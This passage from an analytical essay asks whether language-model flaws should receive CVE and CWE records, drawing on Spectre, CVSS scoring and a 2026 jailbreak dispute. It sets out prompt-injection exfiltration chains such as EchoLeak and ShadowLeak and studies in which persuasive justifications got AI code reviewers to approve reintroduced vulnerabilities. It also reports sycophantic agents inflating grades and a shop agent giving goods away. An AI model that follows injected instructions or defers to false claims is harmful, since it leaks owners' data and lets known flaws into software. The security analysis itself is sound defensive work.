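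| Sycophancy, mail agent | Anyone whose claims the agent reads | The owner's | The agent's tools | Vulnerability if a false claim gets the agent to exceed its permissions; otherwise a weakness |

### Jailbreaks by authorised users

The person who jailbreaks a chat service is usually an authorised user, as wiley was, but the victims are different. The victims of wiley's attack are other customers of the website, which holds their data and ought to protect it. If a jailbreak helps someone write a convincing phishing email, the victims may never have used the model, and the lab holds none of their data.

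The CVE definition doesn't specify whose confidentiality, integrity or availability must be harmed. It seems more sensible to count only harm to the product and to the people and data it serves. On that reading, a jailbreak of a plain chat service reveals a weakness rather than a vulnerability, even though the harm to outsiders may be very serious. A broader reading is possible because the CVE Program's examples of a security impact include an increase in access for an attacker, and malware produced through a jailbreak may eventually get the attacker into somebody's computer. But by the same argument, a compiler would be vulnerable whenever someone used it to build malware. The attacker still has to find a victim and get the malware to run, and any flaw that lets the malware in can have its own CVE record.

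A better argument for calling some of these jailbreaks vulnerabilities is that they bypass a rule about who may do what, which is the kind of rule a security policy sets. Anthropic notes that penetration testing and exploit development are part of security professionals' daily work, and that legitimate cases differ from harmful ones in who does the work and with what authorisation. It expects to block such uses of Claude Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. A user who gets around the block gains something the lab means to reserve for others, much as wiley did.

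A CNA could still reject the report under the rule about imperfect detection techniques. In 2024 the CVE Program gave an example of an exception, a product that explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails. Anthropic's classifiers might have met that description, because Anthropic published a list of what they should block. The current rules no longer include that example, and their listed exceptions do not cover a reworded request that gets past a generally effective classifier. Those exceptions would cover a bug that let every request skip the classifier, but that would be an ordinary software flaw.

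With the mail agent, the attacker can be a stranger and the victim can be the agent's owner, so the difficulty about distant victims doesn't arise. Suppose a lab has trained the model never to forward passwords, and a stranger uses an email to get it to forward one. The email is both a jailbreak and a prompt injection, and it violates the owner's security policy. If the owner instead jailbreaks the agent to send phishing emails, the case is much like that of the chat service, except that the product also delivers the emails.

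In the email tests in *ClawSafety* (2026), the agent rejected messages from unknown addresses however the attacker framed them. Requests for data succeeded most often when they seemed to come from a team lead or direct manager, and attacks that added to a task already in progress worked far better than new requests. An attacker would therefore have had to impersonate a colleague or take over a colleague's account, which is an extra condition but not an unrealistic one.

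In a related case, *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that an agent refused to send an email with a forged sender address. The tester had presented this as a technical challenge and flattered the agent. The agent kept refusing when the tester called the request a harmless experiment with no victim. One case is little evidence of how often such requests work, but it illustrates that a model able to send email is not necessarily easy to jailbreak.

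### The comparison with phones

The term "jailbreak" also applies to phones, where the owner defeats the maker's controls, usually to install software the maker has not approved. The attacker is the authorised user, and there may be no victim, but the bugs that make this possible still receive CVE identifiers.

The CNA rules support this practice. CNAs should not normally count a physical attack on a device as a vulnerability, but they should if the maker has provided a specific defence against the attack and someone can bypass it. One of the CVE Program's examples is a product that "only boots with known good components". The Program makes no exception for attackers who own the device, so a jailbreak can't be ruled out for a CVE solely because the person who did it is an authorised user of the model.

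The comparison between phone jailbreaks and model jailbreaks is weaker in other respects. The vulnerability identifier refers to a specific bug in the phone's code, such as a memory error in the operating system, not to the fact that the phone can be jailbroken. A malicious app could often use the same bug to take over the phone, so even owners who would never jailbreak their phones want it fixed. A jailbreak prompt doesn't put most users of a chat service in similar danger, because it works only for the person who types it.

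The two kinds of control also differ in how reliable they are supposed to be. A phone that checks its software at start-up is supposed to reject every unapproved component, so one bypass shows that the check is broken. A lab knows that its model will sometimes answer a request it should refuse, so the refusals look more like an imperfect detection technique.

The comparison therefore works best for a flaw with a definite mechanism, such as a rare string that switches off a model's restrictions in version 3.1 but not in 3.0 or 3.2. It also works fairly well for the mail agent, because a stranger could use the jailbreak the owner prefers against the owner.

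A phone owner who uses a documented setting from the maker to install whatever they like has not exploited a vulnerability. The CNA rules exclude well-documented changes by an authorised user from what counts as one. Someone who downloads a model's weights and retrains their own copy to stop refusing requests is in a similar position, because the lab gave them the means to change the model, even if it dislikes the result.

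### Hidden instructions and private mail

When a model leaks its context, the disclosure is the harm, so the attacker needs no further step. But the disclosure is harmful only if the reader was not supposed to see the material, and CNAs and labs disagree about whether that applies to a model's hidden instructions.

CVE-2026-126767, filed under MITRE's entry for prompt injection, describes how the chat assistant in OpsTree REMS disclosed its system prompt (its hidden instructions). VulnCheck, the CNA that published the record, rated the flaw as medium and explained that the instructions would help an attacker write further prompt injections. Anthropic, by contrast, says that techniques for making Claude reveal its system prompt "are not cybersecurity risks".

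These positions are compatible because they concern different products. Anthropic has no rule against users seeing the instructions it publishes, so extracting them breaks no policy. OpsTree's instructions were hidden, and VulnCheck apparently inferred that users were not meant to see them. But the record has no mention of a password or customer data in the prompt, and the harm described there would come from a later attack. Under the three-part test, this flaw is closer to a weakness than a vulnerability. VulnCheck can reply that CNAs should err on the side of assigning an identifier when a case is unclear.

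It is much harder to dispute the status of EchoLeak, the name that researchers at Aim Security gave to CVE-2025-32711. This flaw affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's mail and files. According to Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, the attacker needed no access to Copilot and only had to send the employee an email. The attack then went through four steps:

1. The email contained instructions for Copilot, worded as a normal request to its human recipient. Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections missed them.
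2. The employee later asked Copilot about something else, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material.
3. The model followed the instructions and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. A filter that should have removed outside links did not recognise this form of link.
4. The employee's software tried to load the image automatically. It could contact only approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft service that passed the request on to the attacker, along with the details.

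The employee did not have to click on anything. Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May, and the public learned of it on 11 June. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

An outsider could trigger this flaw, and it broke an employer's basic security policy that outsiders may not read its documents. But the harm depended on several components besides the model. Copilot could not send email, so the attacker used the image to get the data out. The official record, the CVE Program's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), lists Copilot as the only affected product and does not name a model. Microsoft classified the flaw as CWE-74, a general entry for injection flaws.

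Repairing the other components can stop one leak but leave the model just as likely to follow instructions in the next email. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, which a researcher discovered in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. A phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide the results in a link, which the user still had to click. A third leak, ShadowLeak, involved OpenAI's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that a hidden instruction in an email could make the agent find sensitive messages, add them to an attacker's web address and visit it. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's computer might have shown no trace of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

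As with SQL injection, these were separate vulnerabilities that depended on one weakness, in this case a model's tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads.

### Sycophancy with and without an attacker

A model can give a sycophantic answer without an attacker, because the tendency comes from its training and any user with an opinion can trigger it by accident. Labs commonly train models on judgements about which of several answers is better. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, notes that people and the automated scorers that stand in for them sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. The paper therefore treats sycophancy as a goal the model has learned, which better instructions won't remove.

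Anthropic reports that an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). The sycophantic answers may have done harm, but only to the person who triggered the flaw, and no security policy was involved.

A model's tendency to agree becomes directly exploitable when the model makes decisions on someone else's behalf. In 2025 Anthropic let a modified version of Claude run a small shop in its office. Employees talked it into giving them numerous discount codes, and it gave away some items, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. In a follow-up that December, *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic says the employees had goaded the model into selling products at a substantial loss.

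Whether this is a security failure depends on who is allowed to set prices. If only the owner is, a customer who talks the shopkeeper into a discount has changed a price without authority, which is a loss of integrity. The same discount is ordinary bargaining if the shopkeeper may charge whatever it likes. Anthropic later added an AI supervisor to approve the shopkeeper's strategies. The news site The Decoder reported that discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, so changes around the model can limit the damage without ending it.

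Researchers have since built tests in which the rules are explicit. In one task from *TACT-Bench* (2026), a simulated customer tries to get a service agent to send a refund to a new email address, which the account isn't approved for. If the agent refuses, the customer suggests that the agent's records are out of date, or says that a friend must not see the refund on the card. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a similar test for an assistant that reads and sends mail. The attacker's email is worded as if the owner had already authorised a reply, and gives the assistant no orders. Instead of trying to override the owner's rules, as in an ordinary prompt injection, the attacker tries to convince the assistant that sending the reply would comply with them.

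### False claims that sway judges and reviewers

The best measurements come from studies of models that grade or review other people's work. Most of these studies measure a tendency closely related to sycophancy rather than sycophancy itself, because the claims come from the person under review, not the model's user. An attacker in this setting has an obvious reason to exploit that tendency.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, asked 14 models to score wrong solutions to maths problems from 0 to 5, then added a persuasive sentence to the solutions without changing the mathematics. Every model gave inflated scores in at least some cases, by up to 8% on average. The most effective technique was to claim that the grader had approved similar reasoning before. Other versions said that an expert had checked the work or flattered the grader, and flattery was among the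 weaker techniques. In one of the worst cases, GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score rose from 3.88 to 4.19. That increase would matter to a student near the pass mark, but the original 3.88 was a bigger problem because it was already generous for a wrong answer.

The effects are much larger when the model has to give a simple verdict. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether each of 497 files of real code contained vulnerabilities. About half did, and the rest were repaired versions. When the prompt strongly asserted that the code was free of a particular type of flaw, GPT-4o mini's detection rate fell from 97.2% to 3.6%. Claude Opus 4.5's fell only from 95.7% to 88.8%, and the other four models' rates fell by 16 to 60 percentage points.

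GPT-4o mini was a poor reviewer even without the false claim. With a neutral prompt, it flagged nearly every file as vulnerable, including about 97% of the repaired ones. The false claim made it flag almost none.

The same study included a more realistic attack on two popular review tools, Claude Code and CodeRabbit. Alexopoulos and colleagues took 33 known vulnerabilities from 20 software projects, reversed the fixes, and submitted the reversals as proposed changes. When the changes had only a bare description, the tools rejected 29 of the 33. Adding stock claims, such as that an expert had written the code, did not help the changes pass and sometimes made the tools more likely to reject them.

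The researchers then had a language model write a detailed justification for each change and revise it after every rejection, up to ten times. This got 32 of the 33 changes approved, for less than $2 per attempt. One justification contained a bogus mathematical proof that nobody could get around the access controls, and the reviewer gave the change 10 out of 10 for security. Four changes had already passed without persuasion, so the justifications won approval for 28 of the other 29. When the researchers reran the successful reviews, Claude Code approved the change 76% of the time and CodeRabbit 66%. But an attacker needs only one approval and can rehearse in private on a copy of the project.

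Falsely reassuring a model that audits code seems to be more effective than falsely alarming it. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, ran 16,572 audits on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, using 11 model configurations. They gave the models notes that appeared to come from a code analysis tool. False notes that a missing safety check was present lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False notes that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

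The false notes in that experiment came through a channel that a deployer would normally trust, so an attacker would need a way to insert them. Code comments are one possible way, but the evidence on them is mixed. Liu and Gao cite one study in which false safety claims in comments helped vulnerable code evade detection, and another, with 100 samples, in which hostile comments had no significant effect on frontier models.

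The most promising defences in both studies change what the reviewing model sees or how it checks claims, without retraining it. Alexopoulos and colleagues restored detection in every affected case by removing the description and, where necessary, the comments and commit message. Liu and Gao had the model check each note against the code in a separate step. This recovered 12 percentage points of accuracy for one model, but the gain for a second was smaller and not statistically significant. Telling the model to be sceptical did not reliably work.

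The rule in the CVE Program's pilot would probably not exclude this attack as unrealistic. Alexopoulos and colleagues cite an industry report in which one in seven proposed changes involved an AI review by late 2025, and open-source projects routinely accept proposals from strangers. If the AI's approval is enough to merge a change, a stranger can exploit the model's deference to put a known flaw back into the software, and the project's review process has a vulnerability. If a maintainer reads every change first, the deference is a weakness, but the maintainer may read less carefully after seeing a score of 10 out of 10.

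## Speculative execution as a precedent for flaws shared by a whole technology

All current language models can be jailbroken to some degree because of how labs build them, not because of a mistake in one product. NVIDIA doubts that an identifier for such a flaw would help anyone fix a particular model. But security teams have had to catalogue a similar problem before. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks on speculative execution, a technique modern processors use to save time. The problem affected billions of devices from competing manufacturers.

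### How a discarded calculation leaks a secret

A processor works much faster than main memory, so a value it needs may take several hundred clock cycles to arrive. The program's next step often depends on that value. The processor then predicts the next step, saves a checkpoint and carries on instead of waiting. This is called speculative execution. It saves time if the prediction was right, and otherwise the processor returns to the checkpoint and discards the results, so the program behaves as if the wrong steps had never run.

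However, returning to the checkpoint does not undo changes to the processor's cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. Anyone who can time how long a piece of data takes to arrive can work out whether it was already in the cache.

Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, used this to read data that a program was supposed to protect. In their simplest example, the victim is a program that receives a position in a list from an untrusted source. It checks that the position is inside the list, reads the byte there, and uses that byte to choose one of 256 entries in a table. Suppose the program's memory also holds a password containing the letter K, which computers store as the number 75. The attack goes as follows:

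1. The attacker sends several valid positions, so the processor starts to predict that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker sends a position far outside the list, which points to the K. The attacker has also made sure that the length of the list is not in the cache, so the check has to wait for main memory.
3. Meanwhile, the processor predicts that the check will succeed, reads the K, and loads entry 75 of the table into the cache.
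4. The length arrives and the check fails. The processor discards the K, but entry 75 stays in the cache.
5. The attacker times a read of each entry. Entry 75 arrives fastest, so the secret byte is 75.

Unoptimised code for this attack read about 10 kilobytes a second on a Surface Pro 3. Kocher and colleagues also wrote a version in JavaScript, the language of web pages, which read private memory from the browser process running it. In a second form of Spectre, the attacker manipulates the processor's predictions about where a program will jump next, so that the victim briefly runs a code fragment the attacker has chosen.

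Meltdown is a more direct attack, in which the attacker's program tries to read forbidden memory belonging to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The affected Intel processors fetched the data and ran the next few instructions before they stopped the program, and those instructions left a trace in the cache. In *Meltdown*, Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) used such traces to read memory at up to 503 kilobytes a second.

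Lipp and colleagues observe that "no security problem arises" at the level of the processor's architecture, the abstract definition of how it should compute. The processors discarded the forbidden results, as required. But the definition did not cover what might remain in the cache, and designers had assumed that wrong predictions were harmless once the processor reversed them. Kocher and colleagues therefore wanted future specifications to state what a processor may and may not leak.

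Spectre is a better precedent for model flaws than Meltdown because it worked on Intel, AMD and Arm designs. Kocher and colleagues attributed Meltdown to a vulnerability specific to Intel processors.

### Three identifiers for billions of devices

The two forms of Spectre received separate CVE identifiers, and Meltdown received a third. Intel assigned the first Spectre identifier. Its official record, MITRE's *CVE-2017-5753* (2018), lists the supplier as Intel, the affected product as "Most Modern Operating Systems" and the affected version as "All". GCVE's copy of the record for the second form lists the product as "Microprocessors with Speculative Execution", also in all versions. A scanner could do little with either description. The first doesn't name the component at fault, perhaps because most users would get their fixes through the operating system.

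The identifiers were still useful as names. GCVE's copy of the first record has 66 references, including advisories in which suppliers such as Cisco, Siemens and VMware told their customers what to do. Other databases added some of the missing detail. For example, *CVE-2017-5754* (2018), the page on Meltdown from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists individual Intel chips.

All three flaws have a CVSS score of 5.6, which is only medium severity. None of the eight ratings used to calculate the score measures how many machines are affected. The software company Red Hat scores the first form of Spectre 5.5 in its *CVE-2017-5753*. It rates the attack as less complex than the official record does, but judges that the effects stay within the vulnerable component.

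Meltdown had a fairly good remedy from the start. Operating systems normally kept the kernel's memory mapped into every program's address space to make switching between the program and the kernel faster. As *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) explains, kernel page table isolation removes this mapping, so an attacker using Meltdown has no kernel memory to read. Developers had designed this defence to stop a different attack. It does not stop Spectre, which makes a program leak memory it is allowed to read.

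The defences against Spectre are partial and can slow programs down. One defence suggested in MITRE's *CWE-1420* is to insert instructions that make the processor wait for the outcome of a check. MITRE warns of significant overhead if developers insert one after every instruction, but expects little or no slowdown if they protect only a few risky passages. Someone has to find those passages first, and the available tools detect only some of them. Kocher and colleagues called all such countermeasures "stop-gap measures".

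### Six years from the first CWE entry to a good one

MITRE submitted its first entry for these flaws, *CWE-1037*, in March 2018, two months after the disclosure. *CWE-1037* describes a flaw in which a processor's optimisations remove or modify a protection that a developer built into software.

CWE-1037 did not fit well, and neither did three later hardware entries. Scott Constable, a security researcher at Intel, explains why none of the four fully described even the first form of Spectre:

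- CWE-1037 was too narrow, because the check that the processor gets wrong need not be a security check.
- CWE-1264 concerned hardware logic for errors and security checks, whereas Spectre exploits ordinary branches in a program.
- CWE-1303 required the attacker and victim to share hardware, but researchers had shown that Spectre could work over a network.
- CWE-1342 implied that the processor should have cleared its internal state, which is often impractical.

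CVE records were less informative as a result. For a flaw it disclosed in 2021, Intel had to borrow the wording of a general entry on side channels, and wrote of an "observable response discrepancy in some Intel Processors". Customers could learn almost nothing about the cause from this description.

At the end of 2021, Intel proposed one new CWE entry. In September 2022, MITRE asked for several, which would replace some of the old ones, so Intel's staff had to work out a hierarchy. They could not do this from Intel's flaws alone, so Intel's competitors AMD and Arm and the security companies Cycuity and Riscure contributed cases that Intel had not encountered. In Dark Reading's *MITRE Rolls Out 4 Brand-New CWEs for Microprocessor Security Bugs*, the working group's leader describes the effort as among the most technically challenging in the CWE programme's history.

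MITRE released the four entries on 29 February 2024 with version 4.14, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2024). CWE-1420 covers any exposure of sensitive information during transient execution, meaning operations whose results the processor later discards. The other three are narrower and correspond to separate causes:

- CWE-1421: the processor lets discarded operations reach data that is off limits to the program, as in Meltdown.
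- CWE-1422: the processor passes incorrect or out-of-date data from one operation to another.
- CWE-1423: programs on either side of a hardware boundary share the processor's prediction records, so one can influence predictions about the other.

With CWE-1420 as a template, Constable could rewrite the vague description from 2021 to name the cause, "a machine clear triggered by self-modifying code". Some older records still have general labels, however. In May 2026, GCVE's copy of the first Spectre record was still labelled CWE-203, which covers observable differences in behaviour.

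This history weakens the argument that model flaws shouldn't be catalogued because the present entries fit them badly. The first entry for Spectre, CWE-1037, also fitted badly, but the chip makers eventually agreed on causes that could each be stated in a sentence. By contrast, CWE-1039, the entry closest to jailbreakability, is as old as CWE-1037 and still has no more specific entries below it.

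### Variants from 2025 and 2026

Researchers and suppliers are still finding new variants. As of July 2026, GCVE's *CWE-1423* listed six vulnerabilities, all published since the start of 2025. Arm's Spectre-BSE, from January 2025, affects four of its Cortex processor designs. Intel published three in May 2025, including CVE-2024-45332 (Branch Privilege Injection), which it scored at 5.6. NVIDIA recorded one in its Jetson devices in July 2025, with a score of 4.7. The latest, Intel's CVE-2025-35979 from 12 May 2026, concerns software running inside a virtual machine and has a score of 6.8 under the newer CVSS 4.0.

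Some of these records are much more useful than those of 2018. NVIDIA's record lists the first safe software release for each device family, so it easily meets NVIDIA's own test for records about models. Intel's records mostly refer readers to a separate advisory for the affected chips.

The boundaries between variants have also moved. *Analyzing and Exploiting Branch Mispredictions in Microcode* (2025) identifies a family of attacks, µSpectre, that exploits wrong predictions in microcode, the processor's own internal instructions. Several attacks that researchers had classed as forms of Spectre or Meltdown, some of them known for years, turned out to belong to this family on some Intel designs. The catalogues can evidently still be used when there is some uncertainty about the boundaries between flaws.

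### How far the comparison goes

The argument from this precedent is that a flaw in a language model can't be disqualified from cataloguing merely because it follows from the design, is common to the whole technology or has no complete fix. Speculative execution is a deliberate feature that competing manufacturers all use, and nobody knows how to remove the leakage completely without unacceptable trade-offs. The CVE Program and MITRE still catalogued the leakage.

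I would accept that much, but the catalogues also had several advantages with processors that they may lack with models.

The most important difference is that speculative execution flaws crossed a clear boundary. People already agreed that a web page should not read the browser's private memory, even though no specification mentioned the cache. Whether a jailbreak crosses a boundary depends on what the request means, so two people can agree on exactly what a model wrote and still disagree about whether it gave improper help with malware.

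Spectre, like attacks on AI models, gives probabilistic results, so the two differ less in reproducibility than they seem to. Spectre's demonstration code makes up to 999 attempts to read each byte, stopping when one value is well ahead of the rest. But the tester can check the result against a known answer. Kocher and colleagues put the sentence "The Magic Words are Squeamish Ossifrage" in memory and checked whether the code recovered it. A tester can also put a secret in a model's context and check whether it comes out, but somebody usually has to judge whether a jailbreak produced anything harmful.

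There has never been a complete list of Spectre variants. Kocher and colleagues warned in 2018 that virtually any observable effect of speculative execution could leak information. The catalogues still work because each record covers a mechanism, such as the predictor for jumps, so an attacker who writes a different program to exploit the same predictor has not found a new vulnerability. Outsiders usually can't sort jailbreak prompts by mechanism.

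Finally, users can check their defences, because Linux can report which known flaws affect a computer's processor. MITRE's example of such a report includes 12 named flaws. MITRE rates this method as highly effective for known weaknesses, though it may miss unknown ones. Deployers have no standard way to check which jailbreak techniques affect a hosted model. Labs could provide one, so this difference could disappear.

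### What Vassilev's theorem proves

Many people go further and say that no lab will ever remove jailbreaks completely. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) treats this as a mathematical fact, citing a proof that Apostol Vassilev of NIST published in *IEEE Security and Privacy* in June 2026. The preprint, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), applies a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem to a model's guardrails. Gödel showed that any consistent set of mathematical rules powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

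Vassilev first assumes an ideal system with unlimited computing power and no limit on prompt length. Its policy prohibits infinitely many prompts. A checker accepts a statement about these prompts only if the statement is true and comes with a proof the checker can verify. The theorem is that for any such checker, there is some true statement it can never verify.

The statement in the proof is that every program that outputs a certain unacceptable prompt is longer than n bits, where n is some large number. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement must be true of infinitely many prompts. If the checker could verify it for one of them, somebody could write a program that searches through prompts and proofs until it finds a verified case, then outputs that prompt. The program needs a fixed amount of code plus the number n,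 which takes up very little space (a million fits in 20 bits). For a large enough n, the program is shorter than n bits, but it outputs a prompt that no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify the statement.

Vassilev's proof does not support the inference that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The unprovable statement is about how short a program could produce the prompt, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing that. MITRE's fix in CWE-1427, which accepts only "CWE-" followed by digits, is a counterexample. It rejects infinitely many prompts, including any request for a pirate poem, even though there are facts about the program lengths of those prompts that no checker can prove. The search program in the proof also goes through the unacceptable prompts one by one, so Vassilev has to assume that a program can already recognise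 them.

A second theorem covers real models, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. Because the number of possible prompts is finite, a complete table of which ones to block exists in principle, so logic alone can't rule out a perfect filter. In practice, the table would be impossibly large, and Vassilev notes that Earth lacks the resources to test every prompt within the length limit.

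Vassilev's informal argument is more persuasive. A request to show how people break bank encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief, and a filter may be unable to tell which. A filter permissive enough to be useful will probably let some harmful requests through too. Anthropic also thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust, according to Resilient Cyber. The claim is therefore plausible for any general-purpose chatbot, though the theorem does not establish it.

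Even a valid proof would be a poor reason to create a CVE record, because a record has to identify affected products and the proof would apply equally to every model. It would be a slightly better reason to create a CWE entry, since a type of weakness can be universal, but developers also need to know how a weakness arises and how to detect and reduce it. Vassilev acknowledges that the theorem gives attackers no recipe for adversarial prompts and defenders no explicit guidance on updating their policies. The theorem therefore does not justify either kind of entry. At most, it would counter the objection that an entry is unnecessary because labs will soon fix jailbreaks for good.

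### What the precedent supports for each model flaw

Context leakage is the closest match. It usually has a clear boundary between people who may see the material and people who may not, and a tester can plant a secret and see whether it leaks. The remedies are similar too. Kernel page table isolation takes the kernel's memory out of the program's reach, much as the shop could take the date of its next sale out of the assistant's instructions. In CWE-1420, MITRE also rates two measures as highly effective, and both would carry over well. The first is keeping mutually distrustful programs in separate address spaces, and a deployer could similarly give each customer a separate context. The second is documenting the behaviour so that users can plan for it, and a lab could state plainly that its model does not reliably keep secrets. The precedent supports a base weakness for context leakage in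 CWE, with CVE records for the deployments that pass the exploitability test.

For jailbreakability, the precedent supports a CWE entry below CWE-1039, and perhaps several once researchers understand the causes better. It gives less support to CVE records, because Intel and others recorded particular ways to exploit speculative execution, not speculative execution itself. A rare string that switches off one model version's restrictions could therefore qualify for a record, but a general susceptibility to clever prompts could not. A technique that works on many labs' models could have one identifier, as Spectre did, with each lab adding its own advisory, but the labs would have to cooperate as the chip makers did.

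Speculative execution is the weakest precedent for sycophancy. Sycophancy is common to many models and comes from how labs train them, and the precedent shows that neither fact rules out an entry. But when a model agrees that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it crosses no boundary like the one between a web page and the browser's memory. The comparison works better for a sycophantic model that reviews code from strangers, because the project's rule about what may enter its code is a clear boundary, and testers can check both the attack and the fix. A CVE record would then be for the review tool that failed to enforce the rule.

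## Scoring the severity of a model flaw

If a stranger can get a code-review tool to approve a known bug, the tool's supplier can publish a CVE record and rate the flaw under CVSS, because somebody has altered software without authority. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to write malware is harder to rate, because CVSS measures harm to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems, and the chatbot's own systems may be unharmed. In that case the score is 0, however dangerous the malware is. Anthropic and OWASP have each drafted a severity scale for AI flaws, but the two measure quite different things.

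### The CVSS formula and a prompt injection in GitLab

GitLab is a service where programmers store code and track bugs and tasks, which it calls issues. CVE-2024-3303 is a GitLab flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. GitLab published the record in February 2025, filed it under MITRE's CWE-1427, and scored its severity at 6.4 out of 10, which is medium.

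The score comes from eight ratings, which GitLab published in the record. FIRST, the association of incident-response teams that maintains CVSS, gives each rating a number, except for scope, which determines the version of the formula to use. In CVSS 3.1, GitLab's choices have these values:

| Rating | GitLab's choice | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network: the attacker can be anywhere on the internet | 0.85 |
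| Attack complexity (AC) | High: success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control | 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | Low: the attacker needs an ordinary account | 0.62 |
| User interaction (UI) | Required: somebody else has to do something | 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Unchanged: the harm stays within the vulnerable component | – |
| Confidentiality (C) | High | 0.56 |
| Integrity (I) | High | 0.56 |
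| Availability (A) | None | 0 |

The formula has one part for the harm and another for how easily an attacker can cause it:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)] = 6.42 × [1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 1] ≈ 5.18

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.62 ≈ 1.18

The total is 6.36, and CVSS always rounds up to the next tenth, so the score is 6.4.

The arithmetic is right, but it is surprising that GitLab rates the effect on integrity as high, since its description mentions only reading a private issue. If the attacker could change nothing, the impact would be about 3.60 and the score 4.8. GitLab may have had a good reason, but the two reports it links to require permission to read.

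CVSS also has only two levels for attack complexity, so it can't distinguish a malicious prompt that works half the time from one that works one time in twenty. If GitLab had chosen "low" instead of "high", the score would have been 7.3.

Analysts can also rate the same flaw inconsistently. In November 2025, CISA scored CVE-2025-10875, a prompt injection flaw in a Salesforce programming tool that let an attacker inject code. It rated the effects on confidentiality and integrity as low and the effect on availability as none, for a score of 6.5. But in a separate assessment in the same record, it described the technical impact as "total". Rating all three effects as "high" would fit that description better and raise the score to 9.8.

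### Why a jailbreak can score 0

Suppose somebody jailbreaks a plain chat service and gets working malware, but no access to anyone's data. The service keeps running normally. If only harm to the product and the people it serves counts, then confidentiality, integrity and availability are all rated "none":

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − 1 × 1 × 1] = 0

The exploitability part can still be as high as 3.9 if anyone on the internet can carry out the attack without an account or a victim's help. But CVSS sets the whole score to 0 whenever the impact is 0. This makes sense for ordinary software, because an easy attack that achieves nothing is not severe. CVSS 4.0 adds ratings for harm to other systems, but it also gives 0 if every impact is "none".

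A CNA could avoid this result by rating the bypassed refusal as a small loss of integrity, which would score 5.3 if the attack were as easy as possible. CISA gave the same ratings and score to another Salesforce prompt injection, CVE-2025-64318, which let an attacker manipulate configuration files.

So a jailbreak could score 0 or 5.3, depending on how one interprets integrity, which is debatable. Either way, the score doesn't depend on what the model wrote, so a jailbreak that produces a rude limerick would score the same as one that produces ransomware if both were equally easy to carry out.

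### The export controls on Fable 5

In June 2026, a disagreement over the severity of one jailbreak led Anthropic to suspend access to two models it had released on 9 June, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos was only for a small group of partners doing defensive security work. On 12 June, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

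According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, it found that many less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had unblocked only routine defensive work, which its classifiers block as a precaution.

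Officials gave a different account. One told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the Commerce Department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos and the administration had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. In the letter imposing the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. Freifeld reported this for Reuters, which saw a copy of the letter. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's response to the problems and said the experience had damaged trust.

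The government's case is hard to judge because the government had not published the order when Just Security analysed it in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. No other agencies reviewed the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the law did not require such a review, S&P Global (2026) reported in July.

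The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic says that government testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, so it is hard to tell how much the new classifier mattered.

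Anthropic complained afterwards mainly that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. A shared scale might have helped with part of the dispute, because both sides could have asked what the technique gave an attacker that other models did not. It would not have settled who should have access to such a capable model, or whether Anthropic had cooperated properly.

### Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks

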